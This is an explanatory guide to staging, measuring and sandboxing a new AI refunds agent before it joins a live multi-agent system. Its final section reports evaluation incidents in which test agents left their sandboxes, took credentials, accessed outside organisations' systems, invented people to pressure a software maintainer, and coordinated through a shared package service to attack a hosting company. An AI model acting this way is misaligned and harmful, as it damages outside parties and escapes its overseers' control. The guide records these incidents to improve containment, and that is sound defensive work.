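# Testing a new AI agent component before it joins a live multi-agent system

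## What is being added, and why it is tested in stages

An AI agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it act. The model reads its instructions and the information it has about the situation, picks an action such as looking up a record or sending a message, receives the result, and picks again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. A multi-agent system is several agents that pass messages or work to one another. Customer service is a typical setting. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer service department with separate agents for sorting cases, troubleshooting and handling escalations, each of which depends on what the others hand over.

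Such systems usually change after they are built. Operators add an agent, swap the model underneath an old one, reword a prompt or connect a new tool. A *component* is any part they can replace in this way: a whole agent, its model, prompt, tool or memory, or the rule that routes work to it. Reid and colleagues point out that even a reworded prompt or one extra tool in effect gives the tester a different agent to test.

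### A refunds agent

An invented online shop, used here as an example, has a customer-service system with three agents. A router reads each incoming message and decides where to send it. An order-lookup agent fetches purchase, delivery and payment records. A reviewer agent checks proposed actions before they take effect. An old script still handles refunds, using a few dozen fixed rules to pay the simple cases and pass the rest to staff. The shop wants to replace the script with a refunds agent that can read a complaint, ask the order-lookup agent for the facts, work out the amount and call the payment tool.

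The refunds agent, frozen in one version for testing, is the *candidate*. The script is the *incumbent*, the component that does the job now. The router, the order-lookup agent and the reviewer are the candidate's *peers*.

Several things could go wrong on the refunds agent's first live day. It could refund the £80 list price of a coat that a customer bought for £60 in a sale. If the payment tool pays a customer but times out before confirming, the agent could try again and pay the customer twice. The router will send the agent anything containing the word "refund", as it did with the script the agent replaces. The script rejected requests it did not recognise, but the agent will attempt them, even when fraud is suspected. The order-lookup agent might reply "return: label issued", meaning that the customer has printed a postage label, and the refunds agent could take this to mean that the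 parcel has arrived and issue a refund. The reviewer might stop that refund, unless it sees only the refunds agent's own summary, which would wrongly list the parcel as back in the warehouse.

In the double payment, the closing message to the customer ("your refund is on its way") is perfectly good. The fault shows only in the *trajectory*, the ordered record of one run: inputs, model outputs, tool calls, messages and results. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, write it as a sequence

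τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

where s is the state of the agent and its surroundings at each step, a is the action taken, and m holds notes such as the time, the tool's identity and the source of a fact. For the double payment, τ contains two payment calls for one order, with a time-out between them. A tester who reads only the last message has no chance of finding it.

### Why an ordinary software test falls short

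The old script was easy to test because the same order always produced the same number. A tester only had to compare that number with the correct one.

The refunds agent offers no such guarantee. A language model samples its output, so two runs on an identical complaint can differ in wording, in the order of tool calls and occasionally in the decision. Some of this variation is harmless, so a test that required one exact transcript would fail good runs as well as bad ones. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) therefore describes correctness for agents in terms of distributions, which means the tester has to decide what spread of behaviour is acceptable. Tests can also miss rare faults. If the agent gets the amount wrong in one run out of fifty, there is about a 67 per cent chance that the error will not appear in twenty test runs.

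The right answer also depends on the state of the world, which the agent both reads and changes through its tools. A parcel in transit on Monday may be in the warehouse on Tuesday, and once the agent has paid a refund, the next lookup returns a different balance. A test with fixed, made-up tool responses misses these changes unless someone builds them in.

Errors can also pass from one agent to another. Huo and colleagues describe runs of 50 to 200 steps in which a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it. In a multi-agent system, somebody else's agent may carry out those later steps. For example, one agent includes the misread postage label in a message, another bases a decision on it, and the reviewer receives it as an established fact.

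Mirto and colleagues set out five mismatches between classical testing and agents, three of which correspond to the difficulties above. The other two are specification and time. An instruction such as "escalate appropriately" does not reduce to pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and an agent that was acceptable at release can drift as its memory fills and the software around it changes. They rightly do not conclude that ordinary tests are useless. If the shop writes a few lines of conventional code that cap any refund at the sum the customer paid, a conventional test can check that code thoroughly, and the limit on the refund for the £80 coat no longer depends on the language model.

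### The stages

More realistic tests are also riskier. Testing a refunds agent with real customers and real payments gives the best evidence about it, but a faulty agent can harm those customers and mishandle their payments. Testers therefore usually make the conditions a little more realistic each time the candidate passes.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Harm a failure can do |
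|---|---|---|---|
| Written criteria and static checks | Excess permissions, mismatched message formats, no agreed limit on amounts | Behaviour, since nothing has run yet | None |
| Sandbox: an isolated environment with dummy payments | Wrong amounts, forbidden tool calls, inability to finish a refund | How real customers write and how untidy real records are | None outside, if the isolation holds |
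| Replay of recorded runs | Behaviour on real past cases | What would have followed once the candidate departs from the record | None to customers, though recordings may expose private data |
| Failure tests | Double payment after a time-out, invented facts when a lookup fails | Slow or overlapping failures that nobody thought to cause | None outside the sandbox |
| Joint rehearsal with the peers | Misread messages, misrouted cases, a reviewer that approves a bad summary | Live volume, real customers' replies, months of gradual change | None outside the sandbox |
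| Shadow running: live inputs, but only the incumbent acts | Wrong proposals on today's cases | The effects of the candidate's own actions | Small: extra cost and exposure of live data, or worse if it can still reach the payment tool |
| Limited release: a small share of real cases | Real payments, customers' reactions, peers' responses | Very rare faults and those that need full volume | Real but bounded: some customers get the wrong money |
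| Full admission | Drift, load, rare cases | How the next version will behave | The whole of what the agent's permissions allow |

The values in the last column change little until limited release, then rise sharply. Restoring the old script takes minutes, but recovering money from customers who received it twice is harder. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring a configuration does not reverse irreversible effects outside the system, so agents with consequential tools also need procedures for remedying the damage. According to the same paper, the number of stages a candidate needs depends on what it can do. An agent that only reads and summarises might go straight from offline tests to a small share of live traffic. Shadow running or human approval of each action may be better for an agent that modifies records, such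 as the refunds agent.

Passing one stage does not show that an agent will pass the next. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, sets the rule that no claim about an agent may go beyond the highest stage at which someone has evaluated it. Suppose the refunds agent completes a month of shadow running without a mistake. The shop then knows that the agent proposes the right refunds, but not whether it pays them correctly, because the agent has not yet called the live payment tool or had a call to it time out.

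A later stage does not replace an earlier one. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which deals with robots and other physical systems, arranges its stages by the assumption each one relaxes, and argues that none makes the others redundant. The same holds for the shop, where a limited release to two per cent of customers might run for weeks without a payment time-out, while a failure test can cause fifty in an afternoon.

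### Ladders in a different order

Published sequences of this kind differ in their order. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* starts with static data, followed by replay, sandbox, shadow running and canary release (another name for limited release). Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on systems that learn by trial and error, lists offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin, shadow running, canary release and full deployment. Replay therefore comes before the simulated environment in the first sequence and after it in the second.

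Much of the disagreement seems to come from how the word "replay" is used. In the service-operations ladder, replay comes before the sandbox because replay supplies production cases with known outcomes, and the sandbox then adds tools and recovery in a controlled state. A digital twin is a running software model of the real system, so it has to exist before anyone can replay anything inside it. The refunds agent also needs the sandbox first, because it will still try to call the payment tool during a replay, and the sandbox can handle that call harmlessly.

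The position of shadow running also varies. *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists it before replay checks and offline regression tests, though the list may not be a strict sequence. One argument for running it early is that a shadowed candidate cannot act, and live traffic is more current than any recording. But the shop would be paying for model calls and showing customers' data to an untried agent to find faults that old recordings could have exposed. Reid and colleagues have no shadow stage. They go from simulation to sandbox to a pilot with extra human oversight, and they concede that this oversight can mask coordination problems that appear once the humans step back. Leaving out shadow running looks risky for a refunds agent, because Qin, Luan and colleagues found in *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) that it exposed faults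 their sandbox had missed.

### Where the methods come from

Most of these stages are older than language-model agents. Record-and-replay debugging was developed for crashes that are hard to reproduce. The programmer records everything that could vary in the run, such as network data, clock readings and the timing of parallel tasks, and can then repeat the same crash as often as necessary. A canary release, named after the birds that miners used to detect gas, sends a new version to a small share of users first. Chaos engineering means causing failures on purpose in a running system to see whether it can handle them. Huo and colleagues cite a 2016 article by Ali Basiri and colleagues for chaos engineering, and a 1990 paper by Jean Arlat and colleagues for the wider practice of fault injection.

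The methods need adapting for agents. Record-and-replay debugging reruns the same program, whereas a candidate is a different program and may leave the recorded path at any step. Canary releases, as Qin and colleagues observe, come from stateless web services, where each request is independent and the old version can handle the next one, but an agent may be halfway through a job. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent delegates searches to others. An update could arrive while agents were working, so the team ran the old and new versions side by side and moved traffic across gradually. Chaos engineering requires a way to make a chosen tool or message fail, and Huo and colleagues report that current agent frameworks rarely provide one.

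### How thin the research is

The literature on validating agents is new and lopsided. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records, plus 49 papers found by other routes, and kept 262 that first appeared between January 2019 and March 2026. About four-fifths of these date from 2025 or later. The main concern is behaviour (broadly, whether an agent does its task acceptably) in 105 papers, safety in 61, interaction among agents in 47, regulation in 35, and whether a system stays valid over time in only 14.

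Adding a component to a live multi-agent system raises questions about both interaction and change over time. Of the 47 multi-agent papers, 36 contribute benchmarks, which are scored sets of tasks. None contributes a method for detecting drift after deployment or an assurance case, which is a structured argument that ties a safety claim to its evidence. Of all 262 papers, the survey classes 125 as dealing with multiple agents but only 20 as dealing with systems that receive updates, and 175 used simulated environments while 54 used real ones.

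These counts measure the number of papers, not their quality. A second reviewer relabelled all 262 papers and put 10 under time, compared with 14 in the first labelling, so the shortage does not depend on one person's labels. It could still depend on one person's screening, because a single reviewer decided which papers to include.

Ge and colleagues used different selection rules and reached a compatible conclusion. Of their 355 papers on engineering agents, 215 cover testing and assurance, more than any other area, but they found much less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation than from controlled evaluation. The ladders themselves are largely recommendations. Qin and colleagues tested theirs over six rounds of upgrades with 15 random seeds, but only on a single agent controlling a simulated robot.

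## Freezing the candidate and writing the pass criteria

Even rewording a prompt produces a different agent, so each test result holds only for the configuration tested. Before it tests anything, the shop therefore needs one document that records the candidate exactly and another that states what would count as a pass.

### What belongs to one version

In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Subodh Lonkar, an independent researcher, writes an agent's configuration as six parts:

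I = (M, P, ℳ, T, C, G)

M is the model, P the prompt and policy text, ℳ the persistent memory, T the tools, C the orchestration logic (the code that decides which step or agent comes next) and G the governance constraints, such as permissions and spending limits. For the refunds agent, the shop would save all six, including the model's sampling settings and the router's rule for refund messages. It would then compute a hash of the saved files, a short code that changes if any file does, and attach it to every test result.

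Some of these parts can change without anybody at the shop touching the code. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives as examples a provider's release of a new model and an update to the documents an assistant reads. If the refunds agent looks up the returns policy on a shared page, a colleague who changes "30 days" to "14 days" there has made a new candidate. Hosted models are harder to freeze because, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) points out, providers sometimes update them without announcing a new version. If the provider offers no fixed version, the shop can at least record its test dates and regularly rerun a known set of cases to detect changes.

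An agent that saves notes to its memory during testing will be slightly different by the hundredth case from the agent that started the first. The simplest remedy is to restore the same memory snapshot before each case and to test the effects of accumulated memory separately.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) observes that a change to a language-model agent does not show which test questions it affects. Testers therefore cannot rerun only the affected questions, as programmers often do with ordinary software by using tools that trace which tests use the changed code. The paper instead estimates an agent's full score from a partial run and the agent's past results on each question. It covers one organisation's benchmark and does not directly measure whether this shortcut catches regressions or leads to the right release decisions, so the shortcut is a weak basis for approving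 an agent that pays out money.

### Four compatibility checks

Once the version is fixed, the shop can compare it with the system it is meant to join. Qin and colleagues define four checks for this, each with its own consequence.

The interface check covers the candidate's inputs and outputs, message formats, dependencies, and the conditions that must hold before and after a call. Suppose the script returned amounts in pence and the refunds agent returns "£60.00" as text. A small converter would fix that, so the agent is conditionally compatible. If the agent cannot work without the customer's full message history, and the router would need rebuilding to send it, the agent is incompatible. Qin and colleagues reject such a candidate without running the remaining checks.

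For the policy check, the tester lists the actions the candidate's permissions allow and calculates what fraction of them the existing rules constrain. A candidate passes only if that fraction meets the threshold, by default at least 0.90, and the rules constrain every high-risk action. If the rules constrained nine of the refunds agent's ten possible actions, it would meet the default threshold but still fail if the tenth were sending money to a card other than the one the customer used. Failure leads to rejection or human review, depending on where the candidate is meant to run.

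The behaviour check compares the candidate's profile with the incumbent's. Each profile consists of six averages taken from trajectories: success, time, retries, policy violations, anomalies and how often a recovery procedure had to start. A candidate that fails stays in the sandbox or in shadow running, even if its success rate is higher than the incumbent's. Qin and colleagues list this among their checks before activation, but the shop can't profile the candidate until it has run. At this point, the shop can only profile the incumbent script and write down how far the candidate may depart from it. Some comparisons, such as time, will be useless because the script takes milliseconds and a language model takes seconds.

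Recovery readiness depends on whether operators could restore the old version, switch to a fallback, stop the candidate safely halfway, and recognise from the available signals that it had failed. Qin and colleagues imagine a robot skill that grips harder and no longer checks the object's alignment first. Every movement stays within the force limit, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check. The shop could have the same problem if its script marks each refund "pending" before paying it, and a nightly job uses those marks to find unfinished payments. If a new refunds agent pays correctly but never writes the mark, the job could not find any payments the agent left unfinished.

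When recovery is possible but fragile, the paper's main text allows activation with monitoring tied to rollback, but the procedure in its appendix instead keeps the candidate in shadow running. The appendix's stricter rule suits an agent that handles payments. If recovery fails outright, the appendix procedure sends the candidate back to the sandbox or to human review.

The four questions transfer to other systems more easily than their default thresholds, which are 0.95 for interface, 0.90 for policy, 0.85 for behaviour and 0.80 for recovery. Qin and colleagues calibrated these thresholds on two sound and two faulty versions of each of three simulated robot skills. Loosening all four by 10 per cent halved the share of faulty versions caught at screening.

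### Why one overall score is not enough

An agent that passes these checks fits the system, but the shop must also decide how well the agent has to do its job. A single target, such as beating the incumbent's average score, can hide serious damage. Commey measured this using wording changes that most people would expect to help.

The experiment tested two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks of 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied text with citations, and following instructions about form. Commey ran every case under five versions of the prompt, from a minimal baseline to a full set of "improved" instructions.

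When Commey added generic rules to the baseline prompt, Qwen's passes on extraction rose from 4 to 22 out of 30, but its passes on answering with citations fell from 26 to 9. The same rules raised Llama's citation passes from 19 to 22, so one model's result did not predict the other's. With the full set of improved instructions, Qwen passed all 30 extraction cases but only 16 of the citation cases. Qwen's total across the three tasks still rose from 50 to 65 out of 90, so a team looking only at the total would have released the improved prompt and lost more than a third of the correctly cited answers.

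The study is small. One person wrote the prompts and the tests, many cases came from templates, and each case ran once per prompt. The citation test checked for citation marks and expected terms, but not whether the source supported the claim. Larger models may react less strongly. But the fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be due to chance, and it shows that an improvement on one task does not remove the need to test the others.

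### The acceptance rule

Lonkar's acceptance rule deals with this by giving different measures different roles. Let Δ be the average difference in score between the candidate and its comparator on the same cases. The candidate is acceptable if

- Δ ≥ δ on at least one primary measure, where δ is the smallest improvement worth having;
- Δ ≥ −ε on every protected measure, where ε is the largest loss the operator will tolerate;
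- it passes every mandatory check, whatever its scores.

The operator fixes the measures and margins first, freezes the candidate, and only then draws test cases that nobody used to build or tune it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the shop might write:

| Role | Measure | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Refund cases settled correctly without staff | At least 0.05 better than the script |
| Protected | Correct amount on the simple cases the script already pays | No more than 0.02 worse |
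| Protected | Suspected fraud passed to staff | No more than 0.02 worse |
| Mandatory | No refund above the sum the customer paid | One breach rejects the agent |
| Mandatory | No permission to edit customers' bank details | Any such permission rejects the agent |

The mandatory rows are there because an average can hide a rare, severe failure. For example, a £6,000 refund on a £60 coat barely changes the mean over several hundred cases. Lonkar prefers to enforce such limits with deterministic code where possible, and accepts a learned classifier only alongside other safeguards.

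The tester compares the margin with a lower confidence bound, which the true difference will exceed with a stated probability, because observed averages alone are not enough for a pass. The candidate may pass, demonstrably fail, or produce inconclusive evidence. The incumbent stays in place in the last two cases, but the shop should record which one occurred, because a faulty agent needs repair and an inconclusive test needs more cases. Any further sampling has to follow a plan made in advance, since a tester who keeps adding cases until the bound clears the margin will eventually pass some bad candidates.

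Lonkar compares the candidate's primary measures with the incumbent's, and its protected measures with those of a fixed reference version. Without the fixed reference, ten successive versions could each lose 0.02 against the version before and leave the system 0.20 worse. If the reference becomes obsolete, a separate test compares the new reference with the old one under its own tolerance ρ. The total loss since the original reference is then at most ε plus the sum of the ρs, assuming the confidence bounds hold and the kind of cases stays the same.

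This framework comes from one researcher, Lonkar, who has tested it only in a statistical simulation with invented scores, never on a working agent. Separating the roles is sensible even without that evidence, but nobody has yet shown that a real team can meet the framework's statistical requirements.

### Correcting an automated grader

Several hundred refund conversations take a long time to mark by hand, so many teams use another language model as the grader. The grader's mistakes do not necessarily cancel out when two versions are compared. If the refunds agent explains its wrong decisions fluently while the script returns only a number, the grader may mark the agent's wrong decisions as correct more often than the script's.

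*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) provides some direct evidence that graders' errors vary between agents. It examined four model graders on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. When the graders also saw the agent's closing message, they accepted more failed work, and the increase varied among the 21 agents tested. A grader checked against the last version of an agent may therefore have a different error rate on the next one.

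Lonkar corrects for this with a second sample of cases, separate from the main test. The automated grader scores the candidate and the comparator on these cases, and so does a more trusted procedure, such as a deterministic checker or human markers following a fixed protocol. The tester calculates how much the grader overstates the candidate's advantage, takes an upper confidence bound on that overstatement, and subtracts it from the lower bound on the main result.

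Suppose the grader puts the refunds agent 0.20 ahead of the script, with a sampling margin of 0.05. On the second sample it overstates the agent's lead by 0.07 on average, also with a margin of 0.05. The corrected lower bound is

(0.20 − 0.05) − (0.07 + 0.05) = 0.03

The shop required 0.05, so the result is inconclusive, although the raw score was four times the requirement. If each of the two bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the combined figure holds with at least 90 per cent confidence, not 95.

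In Lonkar's simulation, each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates. About half the candidates were harmful, with a true score 0.10 below the incumbent's. The grader overrated candidates by 0.25, so the harmful ones appeared to score 0.15 above the incumbent. Without calibration, 2,997 campaigns accepted at least one harmful candidate. About three campaigns would be expected to have no harmful candidates by chance. With calibration, no campaign accepted a harmful candidate.

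The correction depends on a calibration sample that is representative of the main test. Lonkar also simulated a case in which the calibration sample showed an overstatement of 0.05 but the true overstatement in the main test was 0.25, and every campaign accepted a harmful candidate. The shop would make this mistake if it calibrated the grader on easy refunds and then used it on disputed ones. Trusted markers can also be wrong, and the calculation then reproduces their errors.

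Calibration also needs many cases. With 5,000 in each sample, the calibrated rule accepted only 53 to 76 per cent of the good candidates, depending on the grader's bias, and it needed 20,000 to accept them all. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (2026), a study of web agents, found that a paired regression, which combines many automated scores with a few trusted ones, gave better estimates of an agent's gain. This method could reduce the amount of data calibration needs, but the study used a fixed set of past runs, and results may differ for other tasks or graders.

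### How many cases

Part of Lonkar's cost comes from the choice of method. The difference in score between two versions on one case lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded values is likely to stray from the true mean, whatever their distribution. To bound the true difference within h of the observed average, with a one-sided error probability a, the tester needs

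n = 2 ln(1/a) / h²

pairs. For h = 0.05 and a = 0.05, that comes to 2,397.

A normal approximation needs far fewer pairs. It assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve and that the tester knows roughly how much the differences vary. With a standard deviation of 0.4, n = (1.645 × 0.4 / 0.05)², which rounds up to 174. For pass-or-fail scores, this standard deviation means that the two versions disagree on about 16 per cent of cases. If they disagree on 40 per cent, the same precision requires 433 pairs. The shop can measure the disagreement rate in a pilot on other cases, but the approximation becomes unreliable when disagreements are very rare.

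These numbers give only the width of the bound, so a candidate that meets the requirement may still have a poor chance of passing. If the refunds agent's true advantage is 0.10 and the requirement is 0.05, it will pass a test with 174 pairs only about half the time, because the observed average has to reach 0.10 for the lower bound to clear 0.05. The table gives the number of pairs needed for a good chance of passing when a candidate's true score exceeds the threshold by a given amount.

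| Gap | Hoeffding, bound only | Hoeffding, at least 95% chance of passing | Normal, bound only | Normal, 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,397 | 9,587 | 174 | 396 |
| 0.02 | 14,979 | 59,915 | 1,083 | 2,474 |

The 0.02 row applies to the shop's protected measures. An agent exactly as good as the script clears a tolerance of −0.02 by only 0.02, so at the same standard deviation the shop would need 2,474 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of passing. It would need fewer if the agent and the script rarely disagree on simple refunds. The agent also has to pass several tests at once, and a sound candidate with an 80 per cent chance of passing each of three independent tests has only a 51 per cent chance of passing them all.

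All these figures assume that the candidate and the incumbent handle the same cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared a paired test with a standard unpaired formula for 40 pairs of language models and found a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times. Pairing helps because a hard case is often hard for both versions, and subtracting one version's score from the other's removes that shared difficulty.

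When pairing is impossible, *AgentAssay* (2026), a method of regression testing for agents, offers a formula for the runs needed per version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new pass rates, d is the drop between them, and z₁ and z₂ set the rates of false alarms and missed regressions. With 5 per cent false alarms and 20 per cent misses, detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent takes 155 runs of each version, and detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent takes 538. The real miss rate will be higher, because AgentAssay declares a regression only if the observed drop is also at least d. When the true drop is exactly d, the observed drop is smaller than d about half the time.

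AgentAssay also puts the burden of proof on the opposite side from Lonkar. It treats a new version as no worse than the old one until the data show otherwise, so a team that runs too few tests will tend to let a bad version through. Under Lonkar's rule, the same team will tend to keep a good version out, which is the better mistake to make with a payment tool.

For events that should never happen, such as paying twice, the calculation is simpler. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 with n = 300 gives p = 0.99 per cent, so 300 clean runs show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. A shop that handles 2,000 refunds a week could still be paying 20 customers twice each week. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs, which is a good reason to have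 ordinary code block a second payment for the same order.

All these formulas require independent cases. Running 30 complaints ten times each gives a better measurement of those 30, but it does not give 300 independent cases. Several complaints from one customer may also share the same muddled order history. Lonkar advises treating such a cluster as the unit of sampling or using a method that accounts for the dependence.

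### Fresh cases after each fix

Suppose the refunds agent fails 12 of its test cases, including one about a coat bought in a sale. A developer adds a line about sale coats to the prompt, reruns the same cases and gets a better score. Part of that gain may be real, but the agent may still get shoes wrong. Because the developer chose the fix by looking at the answers, the score no longer estimates how the agent will do on new complaints.

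Scores can rise even when no fix works. Suppose a team scores ten versions of a prompt on 100 cases each, and all ten have a true pass rate of 80 per cent. If their chance errors are independent, the best version will score about 86 per cent on average, so reporting that score would overstate the true pass rate by about six points. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) addresses the general problem, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting, and gives an algorithm for reusing held-out data safely by controlling what the analyst learns from them.

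Without such an algorithm, the team needs new cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) works out how many. If T versions each get their own test set, and all T scores (from 0 to 1) are to lie within h of the truth with error probability a, the total is

N = T ln(2T/a) / (2h²)

For ten versions, with h = 0.05 and a = 0.05, the team needs about 12,000 cases, or 1,200 for each version. If the team had fixed all ten versions in advance, it could have tested them all on one shared set of 1,200. It needs ten times as many cases because each result can influence the next version.

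Lonkar also requires fresh samples, and tightens the test with each attempt. Candidate number j gets an error allowance proportional to 1/j², so the tenth candidate's allowance is a hundredth of the first one's, and the total stays within 5 per cent however many candidates are tested. The count does not restart after a rejection. Lonkar separates the data into a development set for debugging, a validation set for choosing between designs, and an audit set that stays closed until the candidate is frozen. Once a developer uses an audit result to change the agent, those cases are no longer fresh for the changed version.

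Old cases are still useful for regression testing. Zhou recommends a frozen suite of core tasks and past failures, rerun whenever the model, prompts, retrieval method or underlying documents change. The coat case should stay in it permanently so the shop can tell if that fault returns. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a suite that runs on every change. AgentAssay's formula implies that a suite of that size can reveal a large drop but will often miss a drop of five points.

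The supply of fresh cases therefore limits how often the shop can run a confirmatory test on a new version. If it receives 400 suitable refund complaints a month and needs 396 pairs for its primary measure alone, it can run about one such test a month. Between tests, the developers can try as many prompts as they like, as long as they use other cases.

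## Building the isolated test environment

Once the refunds agent is frozen and its pass criteria are written, the shop can run it for the first time, in the sandbox. Mistakes there are harmless only if the isolation works. In July 2026, three organisations with long experience of testing AI models discovered that agents under test had acted on real companies and people outside the sandbox.

### Three tests that reached the outside world

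All three cases involved cybersecurity exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated computer system. To measure what the models could do, the testers switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

Anthropic told its Claude agents that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

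Anthropic lists precautions that could have prevented this or made it less likely, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs. Spot checks afterwards would not have been enough, because a random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company announced at the end of August that it would restart testing, with changes to containment and monitoring and new rules for outside testers.

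The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agents never broke out of their virtual machines; they used the internet access AISI had given them. AISI ended the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. Its testers must now justify internet access each time, and it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

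OpenAI's environment was meant to keep agents off the open internet and apart from one another. But the agents could install software from an internal package service, and many runs used the same credential for it. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that agents used this service to leave each other messages and later, through a previously unknown flaw, to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reviewed the incident for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

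OpenAI had several chances to stop this. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. On 5 and 6 July, after the package service had failed, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs and restricted the service. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own monitoring caught the intrusion. Hugging Face published that account three days before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious. OpenAI's plan, which Wijk and colleagues did not assess, now includes tighter network and access controls, more layers of confinement, regular automated security tests and better monitoring.

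These cases do not show how often a refunds agent would leave its sandbox, because the testers had told capable models to attack things and removed the usual filters. But in each case, some agents could not finish the task by the intended route, or believed they could not, and looked for another. A shop's refunds agent could easily end up in the same position, for example if its order lookup is broken.

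### A sandbox for the refunds agent

The computing environment that uses the fewest resources is a separate process, an ordinary program with restricted rights on a machine that also does other work. A container gives the program its own files and its own view of the network, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the other programs on the machine. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, so a fault in one is less likely to expose the others.

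*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that created 3.1 million container sandboxes in two weeks for training coding agents. The containers share a kernel, and the paper does not claim that they would withstand a malicious neighbouring container. Giving each sandbox its own small virtual machine would have required different hardware or an extra layer of virtualisation, but such machines can start quickly. In the paper's comparison, one system restored a small virtual machine from a saved snapshot in 0.08 seconds, while Amazon's service took 2.18 seconds to create a somewhat larger container.

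The refunds agent writes no code and calls only a few tools, so the shop can compromise by putting the whole test system in one virtual machine, with no connection to production, and giving each test case a new container inside it. This should add little expense. Yan and colleagues report that their sandboxes cost 1.7 to 4.0 per cent as much as the graphics processors that ran the models. The shop's percentage will differ because it pays for each model call rather than for processors.

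The shop blocks all network connections except the few that the agent needs. The refunds agent needs one outside service, its model provider, and reaches it through a gateway that forwards only model calls. Test versions of the order-lookup service and the payment tool run inside the virtual machine. In single tests at Amazon, rules on inbound and outbound traffic raised the time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds, which would add ten minutes to 400 cases run one after another.

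Every exception weakens the isolation, because an agent can attack any service it is approved to use, such as OpenAI's package service (InfoQ, 2026). The software-development platform GitLab runs automated agent jobs, called flows, in a sandbox that by default allows connections only to the local machine and GitLab's own services. GitLab also offers an optional list of more than a hundred outside domains for developers, but its *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that an agent could use them to carry data out.

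A test sandbox needs rules for incoming connections as well as outgoing ones. Yan and colleagues found that an unrelated container could run commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, and so could have altered a test's files and its score. Each sandbox now has its own access token, which callers must present.

Blocking the network makes the test less realistic. When Yan and colleagues blocked outgoing traffic, 11 of 500 reference solutions to programming tasks got a different verdict. If the refunds agent normally reads a courier's tracking page, it will fail in the sandbox unless the shop supplies a local copy, even if its judgement is sound.

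For each run, the shop issues a new credential that expires when the run ends and works only on the test order database and the dummy payment tool. This takes some engineering time, and a slow run may outlast its credential and fail halfway. But the shop can trace every call to one run, which is much harder when runs share a credential, as OpenAI's runs did.

The live payment key should not exist anywhere in the environment, even briefly. GitLab warns that a flow's setup script runs outside the sandbox with the user's access tokens present. On rented cloud machines, programs can often fetch credentials from a local "metadata" address, which Amazon's outgoing-traffic rules block.

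For test data, the shop can copy real orders and mask the personal details, or it can invent orders. Masked records stay as untidy as real ones, with orders split between two parcels or paid partly with a gift card. The masking has to be consistent, because a customer who becomes "Customer 81" in the orders table and "Customer 340" in the payments table no longer has a usable history. Free text is harder to mask. For example, a complaint about a coat arriving too late for the only wedding in a named village that weekend still identifies the customer after their name is removed. Invented records avoid that risk but are usually too neat, so the shop might use masked orders with rewritten complaints.

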